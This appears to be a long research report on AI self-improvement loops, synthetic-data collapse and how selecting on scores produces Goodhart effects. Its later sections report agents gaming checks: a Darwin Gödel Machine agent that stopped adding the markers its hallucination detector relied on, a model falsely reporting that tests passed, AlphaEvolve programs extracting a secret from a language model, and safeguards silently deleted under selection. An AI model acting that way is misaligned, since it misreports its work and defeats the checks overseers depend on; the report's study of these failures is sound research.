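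In a second experiment, the model chose settings for its own training, such as the learning rate, to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Selection mattered much more here, as the outer loop raised the share of choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because good settings could solve them. Still, the difference between the experiments makes sense, because a language model is already good at restating a passage, but one with a billion parameters probably can't predict well which learning rate will suit it.

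Once the outer loop has finished, the model writes data for new passages without anyone comparing different versions. Selection on earlier passages has given it foresight about later ones, much as Campbell described.

### What happens when models copy themselves

SEAL's statements go through one round of training and are based on a passage that someone else wrote. A longer chain, in which each model learns only from the output of the one before, is much riskier. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that such chains can lead to model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes two stages in their results. First, small errors accumulate and the model drifts from the original data, and later, rare events disappear for good.

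*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times and make a new die that matches the results. There is a 16% chance we never roll a 2, since (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16. In that case the new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any die we copy from it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) works out how fast this happens in simple models. The time a model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text, so the rarest words disappear first.

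Information is lost in this process because each copy is based on a limited sample, and nothing restores what the sample missed. The loss doesn't come from bad decisions, so these early experiments are weak evidence about a system that writes training data for a purpose. But such a system also learns from a limited sample of its own output, so it can lose rare cases in the same way even if every example it writes is sensible.

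#### Keeping real data

One remedy for model collapse is to keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) points out that in many earlier studies, each model's output replaced the previous data. When the researchers added the new data to the old instead, the models did not collapse. This is closer to how companies train models, since they don't normally throw away human writing.

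Accumulation may not always be enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), a paper on image generators, cites work in which performance fell even though generated data was only a small part of the training set. Adding fresh real data in every round protects better, because it can restore rare cases that the model has lost.

#### Using a verifier

Another remedy is to filter the output before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the images became much worse. To filter them, the researchers used a second model to score how real each image looked and kept the best 10% for each digit. When the scoring model had been trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached an error score of 21.2, close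 to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker scoring models, progress stopped early or reversed.

They found a similar pattern when a small language model learned to summarise news. In each round they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. Performance rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, performance stayed near its starting level for 15 rounds, so unfiltered training doesn't always cause a visible collapse.

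The generator improved because the judge knew things that it didn't. Yi and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers and a verifier accepts only data that roughly fits its own beliefs about them. If each round uses enough data for random noise to be negligible, then

distance from the verifier's belief after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × original distance

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The model therefore converges on what the verifier believes, whether or not it is true. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

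Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate centres on 11, and each round of filtering halves the model's distance from that estimate. A model that starts at 7 moves to 9, then 10, then 10.5, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 3 to 0, then rises toward 1. If the model had started at 9.5, filtering would have made it worse in the long run. A verifier that improves a weak model can therefore make a strong one worse, and an early gain doesn't show that more rounds will help.

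A model that checks its own work also has this problem, because its judgement may contain the same mistakes as its output. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* studies programming models trained repeatedly on their own code. It finds that the filter stays tied to actual correctness when it accepts only code that compiles or runs correctly, but not when the model approves its own code. Compiling only shows that code is valid, so even a crude outside test can provide a link to correctness that the model's opinion lacks.

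### Which mistakes can be found and undone

Notes are easier to repair than parameters because a person or an agent can read a list of lessons and delete the one about millimetres. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also argues that improving the text around a model avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model had already learned. When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to train a model on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. They could have restored an earlier copy, but that would also have removed everything the model had learned since.

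Notes are easy to repair only if the system keeps the old ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its notes at every step. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. Their own system, ACE, adds and edits separate entries partly to prevent this. On the standard AppWorld tasks, it averaged 70.3% with separate entries and 56.9% without them.

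*RAG Collapse* reports that a model's answers lose variety when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. A system could therefore gradually lose variety from one generation to the next even if its parameters don't change.

Damage to parameters is harder to see as well as harder to reverse. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that when language models are trained repeatedly on their own output, their factual accuracy can decline while their writing stays fluent. A reader who judges such a model by how well it writes could miss the decline.

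On this evidence, notes need scores least when they come from actual attempts with visible failures and the system keeps each lesson separate. Skills and instruction files that a model writes in advance are as easy to remove as notes, but they have shown little benefit without testing, and their small drawbacks are hard to detect. Self-made training data can work for a single round, especially when it restates reliable outside material. Over many rounds it needs fresh data or an outside filter, because a model can't recover information from its own output once that output has lost it.

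## Is there still selection when AI systems help build the next model?

ELITE and SelfSearch improved their agents while leaving the foundation models unchanged. An agent that helps build the next model changes how that model is trained, for example by rewriting the training code, changing the data mix or adjusting the learning rate. To find out whether such a change helps, someone has to train a model with it. This can take minutes for a tiny model and months for a leading one, so model size largely determines how many changes anyone can test.

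### Autoresearch keeps an edit only if the loss falls

The simplest loop of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits a script that trains a small language model, runs the script for five minutes and measures the validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous script. The agent can run about 100 experiments in one night, according to turab45's *karpathy/autoresearch*, a developer's guide to the program.

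Autoresearch makes directed edits, but it still selects among them by undoing every edit that fails to lower the loss. This distinguishes it from the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that barely improved, which also had a single lineage and no archive.

Fortune (2026) reported that the entrepreneur Tobi Lütke left autoresearch running overnight and got a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. It also noted that this isn't quite self-improvement, because the agent doesn't refine its own training. The small model the agent trains has about 50 million parameters, far too few to do the agent's job. The five-minute limit on training also favours changes that help a model learn quickly at the start, some of which may not help in a longer run.

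### Classical tuning did about as well as a model editing code

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to compare language models with older tuning methods that have no built-in information about language models. One such method, TPE, tracks which settings have tended to give good and bad results, then tries settings more typical of the good ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it toward those that worked.

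Each method had 24 hours of training time and three separate runs. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the model's depth and learning rates, but one let the language model rewrite the whole training script. The table gives the average of the best losses, measured in bits per byte of text (lower is better), and the share of trials that crashed because they ran out of memory.

| Method | Best loss | Out of memory |
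|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 | – |
| Language model chooses settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Language model edits the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model edits the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with advice from Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

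When the smaller language model could only choose settings, it did worse than random search. It stayed close to its starting settings, so its runs rarely crashed, but it found little improvement. Letting the language model edit the code helped a lot, and with Opus 4.6 the result nearly matched TPE's. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the language model still fell short of the best classical method, but the difference of 0.0002 is much smaller than the variation between runs.

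The best results came from a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30% of them a language model receives the proposal, the state of the search and the recent results, and can substitute its own settings. Once, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and the language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. The language model also chose a memory-saving attention pattern, which CMA-ES had no information about. But when Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the loss was 0.9902, worse than with CMA-ES alone.

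All of these methods used scores, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without selection. But scores can take a search a long way when trials are quick. With more than 300 trials, TPE matched a model that knew a lot about language models, though TPE had no such knowledge. The models were from early 2026 and worked on one small task without tools, and later models may well do better. The advantage of running many trials would also shrink if each one took a day.

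### Post-training a model with 30 billion parameters

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on a much larger model, a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron. Their agents worked on post-training, the stage in which developers further train a model for particular abilities after it has learned from a huge body of text. The aim was to do well in a public contest on logic puzzles.

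In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel. One reran the original recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the data and training code, launched the training runs, fixed failures and scored the resulting models. Another agent then read the results and wrote the instructions for the next round.

Only the written instructions passed from one round to the next, not trained models or edited code. Every agent started from the same code, which people had checked. The instructions included the best settings so far and a growing list of ideas not worth trying again. They resemble the notes in ACE, except that they summarise measured results. An earlier version had specialised agents building on each other's unfinished work, as a human team might. Shi and colleagues abandoned it because unnoticed variation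 accumulated along with the intended changes, though they give no figures for how badly it did.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score of 0.86 put the system eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the top human entry at 0.87. In the third round, the agents improved the model's results on equation puzzles, its weakest area on the internal test. The internal score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. When an agent gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score for them fell but the leaderboard score did not. In the fourth round, the agents were therefore told to look for changes that might lower the internal score while improving the leaderboard score, and this worked.

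Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that an automated loop can revise the rules of its own search. But they had already given the agent that sets the instructions permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent applied those rules well. It could not have detected the problem without a second set of scores, which came from outside the loop.

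The system also read the leaderboard after every round, so 0.86 is not a held-out result and may be slightly too high. The result comes from a single campaign on one model and one contest. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with, so those runs show only that the process can finish at those sizes.

### Expensive trials make judgement more valuable

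Four rounds of eight agents produced 32 candidates, four of which repeated the original recipe. Autoresearch can try three times as many in a night. Shi and colleagues estimate that a trial costs about 1,000 times as much at their scale, and say that results took hours or days. A researcher can also cheaply repeat a small model's run to check that a gain isn't luck, whereas each repeat with a large model uses up a trial that could have tested a new idea.

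Suppose a laboratory can afford four full-scale tests, and 5% of its ideas work at that scale. If it picks ideas at random, the chance that at least one of the four works is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

or 19%. If it can choose ideas well enough that 40% of those it tests work, the chance rises to

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. The better choices could come from judgement, or from small experiments that stand in for the full-scale test. Small experiments only help if their results carry over. The internal test in A-Evolve-Training was such a substitute, and it worked for two rounds before it became misleading.

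Smaller projects also rely on substitutes. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that post-trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer science questions. The first version scored zero on a small trial evaluation. The agent traced the problem to the format of the training examples, changed the format, and also changed its rule for choosing which saved copy of the model to use. It used the trial evaluation both to decide what to edit next and to choose the final version.

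### TasteVal: choosing experiments with a clear score

Judgement can replace some of these trials only if models are good at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. This limits how much programming skill affects the outcome. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

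Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They then calculated

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed

for reaching the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed a great deal between tasks. The model's runs also cost about $280 each, against about $9,100 for the experts'.

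Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how long they took, have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The models are therefore improving much faster at reaching a good result in fewer trials than at reaching better results.

But the models still need trials. In the standard set-up, the model sees a score for every submission, calculated on data like those in the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scores and how they were calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see the scores.

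In almost every run without official scores, the models built their own test set. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real scores poorly. Both models thus made a new basis for selection, and the quality of the test they made partly reflected the quality of their judgement.

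#### Predicting a result without running the experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn also used 1,173 experiments from the main runs to test how well models could predict an experiment's score. They gave each model a description of the experiment, along with the earlier experiments in that run and their scores.

Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change between one experiment and the next. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they would close 90% of it by October 2030, though Jaffe and Sherburn's trend line assumes that models will eventually reach 0.21.

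This directly measures the foresight that Campbell and his critics argued about. Current models can predict a good deal about an experiment's results, which helps them choose what to try first. But their predictions are still far from good enough to replace the experiment, and the ones measured here drew on scores from earlier experiments.

More thinking may substitute for some trials. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think at length between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

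Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, although no human submission did either. The tasks had quick, reliable scores, and TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth working on.

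### Shadow evaluations: bad reviews that changed little

Agents did much worse when they had to write a whole research paper. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford and five other institutions tested this with "shadow evaluations", which R&D World described in 2026. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to a major conference. The agent had six days, web access, computing credits and $3,000 for model calls. The original paper's human authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

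The reviewers rejected both of these papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they had trouble deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and recognising when an approach had failed.

The researchers had told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by another agent and by several outside tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But the agents mostly carried on in the same direction. When the tools disagreed, they gave too much weight to the most lenient one. One agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after another rejection. Neither agent had spent half its money.

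This loop had plenty of evaluation but very little selection, because the agents didn't drop the work that the reviews had found wanting.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Members of the core team had also publicly argued that rapid self-improvement is unlikely soon. A better scaffold might have helped, but a second run with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra showed nearly all the same failures. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to read the logs of pilot runs and repair the scaffold, it relied heavily on a single example and did not fix the underlying faults.

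Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, not far below the best experts, so a weak model is probably not the whole explanation. Each TasteVal task had a fixed problem and a score that rose when the work improved. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, and they received criticism in words, which they could explain away.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

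Work at the leading companies includes both kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a sequence in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, test the idea at larger scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add "winning ideas" to a main training run. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, but high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

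A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for tasks that agents finished on their own. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 29% of those that involved building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). People therefore still do or correct much of the work of making the tests that selection depends on.

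People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was theirs but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

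So far, agents seem to have increased testing rather than replaced it. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's computing capacity also grew, so agents may not account for all of the increase. But there is no sign that researchers are adopting changes suggested by agents without testing them.

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's report at length. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of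 AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate of that share as around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

Most of this help came from AI working as an assistant, and staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

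Some research systems require human approval for certain steps. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), an agent diagnoses problems in a model's training, writes new tools for itself and proposes the next change without supervision. It can draft a full training run, but a person has to approve it. It also recommends which versions of the model to keep and which to drop, and a person confirms the choice. The developers require human approval at these steps because the steps are expensive or hard to reverse. A mistaken recommendation would also do the most damage there.

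*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October RAND paper (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. But it found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also notes that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, or how much computing power it gives to AI-directed experiments. Without those figures, outsiders can see that agents do a growing share of the work, but not how much of the selection they now do.

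## What does selecting on a score do to the systems that are kept?

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring systems also selects for whatever besides ability raised their scores, whether people or agents run the tests. That can be luck, a habit that helps only on the test tasks, or a way to score well without doing the tasks. Traits that the test doesn't measure can also disappear without anyone noticing.

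These are cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four variants of the law, which differ in why the measure stops tracking the goal. The differences matter because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, a longer test reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it can also speed up the loss of safeguards.

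### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each of which would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. It tests each agent on 60 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points. On average, the highest of 80 independent scores lies about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring agent appears to solve about 55% of tasks, a 15-point gain that is due entirely to chance.

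Now suppose the researchers test this agent on another 140 tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its top agents. It solves about 40% of them, because its luck doesn't carry over. If they pool all 200 results, the score is

(60 × 55.3% + 140 × 40%) / 200 ≈ 44.6%

This still includes 4.6 points of false gain because the agent was picked for doing well on the first 60 tasks. The 140 fresh tasks alone would give a fair estimate.

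Real agents differ in quality, so a high score usually reflects ability at least in part. Luck on this scale can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, though it could easily explain a gap of a few points between two searches.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when each round uses fresh test questions. If the true quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of s, and the noise that differs between them has a standard deviation of e, then

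real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate = s² / (s² + e²)

In the example with 80 equal agents, s is 0 and none of the lead is real. If s is 3 points and e is 6 points, the real share is 9/45, or one fifth, so a measured lead of 10 points reflects a real lead of 2 points.

Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, fixed selection set. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

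The loops' final scores on the selection set were 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. On the banking task, loops with 16 questions raised their selection score by 12.5 points, but their held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The problem was worst when the starting point was already good. The table shows the gains that a loop using the newer Qwen3.5-4B and the prompt optimiser GEPA would have reported from their selection sets, next to the gains on held-out questions.

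| Search and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen loop, question sorting | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen loop, bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question sorting | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

One reason is that good edits become rare. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out questions, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. Suppose an edit lowers a system's true score by 5 points, and the noise in its measured effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. The edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 2.6 points in those cases. A system could therefore get steadily worse even though every edit kept appeared to improve it.

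Selecting on noisy scores didn't clearly make the final systems worse in the main experiments. Noise distorted the loops' measured progress much more consistently than it harmed the final result. A lucky score makes the current version harder to replace, which may keep out some bad edits along with good ones. Larger selection sets improved the real results on question sorting, but not on mathematics. They didn't help GEPA either, perhaps because smaller sets let it try many more candidates on the same budget. Stricter rules for accepting edits were no better over whole runs.

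### Why a best-so-far curve always looks like progress

Many papers plot the best score found so far. After t steps, this is

best so far = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

where s₁ to sₜ are the scores of the individual versions. Adding another number to a list can't lower its maximum, so the curve can rise or stay level but never fall. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the curve will climb by about 6 points on average.

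*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) presents a curve of this kind for a system that does legal work, such as writing a memo from a folder of documents. A model analyzes the system's failures and edits the system's instructions, tools and reference material. This loop ran for ten steps on ten difficult tasks and kept a new version only if that version scored higher than the last one kept.

The scores of the new versions swung by several points from one step to the next, but the best-so-far score rose from 45.3% to 55.8% with GPT-5.4-mini. Geng and Liu say the rule turns noise into a "monotone, non-decreasing climb", and they treat the result as lasting improvements. But the rule would produce a climb even if no edit helped. They used the same ten tasks to choose the versions and to measure them, so the curve can't show how much of the 10.5-point gain was luck. Running the final version on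 other tasks would show that.

Geng and Liu also report that a second loop with a different model ended within 0.4 points of the first. Both loops used the same tasks, so this is weak evidence that the edits would work elsewhere. The finished system raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points across 1,251 legal tasks with four models. But it has separate instructions for each task, so this isn't a clean held-out test of the loop either, even though the developers took steps to keep answers out of the instructions.

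### Some real gains exist only on the test

An agent can also be truly better at the test tasks but no better at anything else. Unlike a lucky score, this gain persists when researchers rerun the same tasks. Some of the inflation Hu and Tang measured may be of this kind, because an instruction that happens to suit 16 particular questions will keep doing well on them.

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad: place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. They told AlphaEvolve to write a program that worked for every n, but scored the programs only on grids where n was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. It found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but when the researchers tried one of these on other grid sizes, its results were inconsistent.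 The best tiling for a perfect square follows a slightly different pattern from the one that works for every n, and the score did not reward programs for finding the general pattern.

This resembles extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in the extreme cases that selection picks out. If a person writes a program that tiles perfect-square grids well, it probably tiles other grids fairly well too. That assumption is much less safe for a program that a search has pushed to the best possible score on perfect squares.

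General-purpose edits, such as the line-editing tool, should carry over better. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine using only Python tasks from Polyglot, the resulting agent did slightly better on Python than one from a search that used all the languages, and worse on the other languages. It still did much better on those languages than the starting agent, so most of what the search found was general.

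Gains from other searches have transferred less well, including some that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored on private tests and those from the two score-guided systems that Ren and colleagues compared with ELITE. Gains are most likely to disappear when the test is small or narrow, the search uses it many times, and the system has already made the generally useful improvements.

More varied tests help. Georgiev and colleagues got better results when AlphaEvolve worked on a family of related problems in one run. It also discovered more general methods when they showed it earlier solutions only for small cases. With less detail, it seemed more likely to look for the underlying pattern.

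### One agent removed the evidence that it had failed

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a self-improving system could make itself safer if its score included safety. They tried this on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes made up a tool call and its result when its input was very long. In one log, the model reported that it had run six tests on a piece of software and that all had passed, when it had not run any.

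The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. They tested each agent on three programming tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log had no imaginary tool calls, and a second if it also used real tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

To detect imaginary tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real call. When the model imitated a call in its own text, it tended to copy the markers too, so markers in that text showed that the call was imitated. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents during self-editing, because agents had gamed the score more often when they could see that code.

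In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use, so it could detect when the model had described a call that never happened and remove the description from the output. Fewer invented results reached the output, but the model could still produce them, so the fix was partial.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped adding the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. A comment in the code described the edit as a move to a more structured format. The model still invented tool calls, but it had no markers to copy into them, so the detector found nothing.

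This fits the variant called causal Goodhart, because the markers and the hallucinations normally appear together, but removing the markers doesn't remove the hallucinations. It isn't clear that the model understood how the edit would affect its score. Selection doesn't require that understanding, since it favours any edit that disables a detector, even an accidental one. In adversarial Goodhart, by contrast, an agent exploits the measure to serve its own goal. Selection could also favour that kind of deception, as in Harris's model.

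Agent 114's trick works on any task, so a held-out test with the same detector would not have exposed it. The researchers found the trick by reading the code. Going by the score alone, they would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96.

Georgiev and colleagues report similar behaviour, which they call a "cheating phenomenon", in AlphaEvolve. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a limited number of points, so a program can pass with a function that dips below zero between them. Other programs exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the test.

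In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to learn the function's value at a point, or to put simple questions to a language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. At first, the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded their questions so that the model mentioned the function in its reply, and the best programs were the ones that got it to do so fastest.

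The loophole came partly from an effort to prevent overfitting. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions so that it couldn't succeed by specialising in one type. Each program therefore needed hundreds of calls to the language model, so they could afford only a very cheap model, which was easy to trick. They then restricted its replies to yes or no. This stopped the leak, but the model often gave wrong answers, which made the scores noisier.

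### Safeguards can disappear while the agent still behaves well

A test may also leave out a trait entirely. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies what happens to overlapping safeguards when a loop keeps edits that raise task success. One agent in the study operated simulated apps and kept notes containing login details. In some tasks, the notes included another user's working password, which the agent didn't need and wasn't supposed to use.

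Four written safeguards protected against misuse. The notes listed each password's owner, and the agent's instructions were to check a password against the user's own records, confirm the account after logging in, and never act for anyone else. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either listing the owners or checking the user's records was alone enough to keep misuse at or below 5%, the researchers' limit for calling an agent protected.

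If one safeguard is enough, deleting another has almost no visible effect. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new misuse in 1.6% of runs on tasks with a trap, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. The first kind, which So and colleagues call masked, still reduces the margin, which is the number of further safeguards that can fail before misuse passes the limit. The original agent had a margin of 2.

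The researchers ran 411 improvement loops in two settings. In most loops, each step proposed deleting one safeguard, and an acceptance rule compared the agent before and after the deletion on a fresh batch of tasks, usually 40. The table shows five rules in the password setting, with six loops per rule. The last column gives misuse when the final agents ran with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| Rule for accepting an edit | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
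|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| More tasks solved, low misuse in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, still protected after removing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Statistically significant gain in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Checking for misuse kept the agents safe with the model used in the loop, but they still lost their spare safeguards. This mattered when a weaker model replaced the original, because the weaker model relied mainly on the label naming each password's owner. Two stronger models showed little extra misuse. The weaker model solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few people would choose it for this job.

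In the password setting, the deletions had almost no effect on task success, and the simplest rule accepted many of them by chance. Requiring a statistically significant gain prevented most of these chance acceptances. But that requirement fails when a safeguard lowers task success, because deleting the safeguard then produces a real gain.

So and colleagues showed this in their second setting, where an agent cleaned up files on a simulated server and had to ask the owner before deleting anything. They chose the share of tasks on which the owner would not reply, which determined how much task success the agent lost by keeping this safeguard. When the loss was 15 percentage points, loops that used batches of 20 tasks kept the safeguard in all six runs, while loops that used batches of 40 lost it in all six.

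A rough calculation explains why the longer test did worse. If the new agent never fails a task that the old one solved, the researchers' significance test requires at least five tasks that only the new agent solves, because

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

is below the threshold of 0.05, while 0.5⁴ is above it. Removing a safeguard that costs 15 points produces about three such tasks in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. The longer test is better at detecting the gain, and so more likely to approve the deletion.

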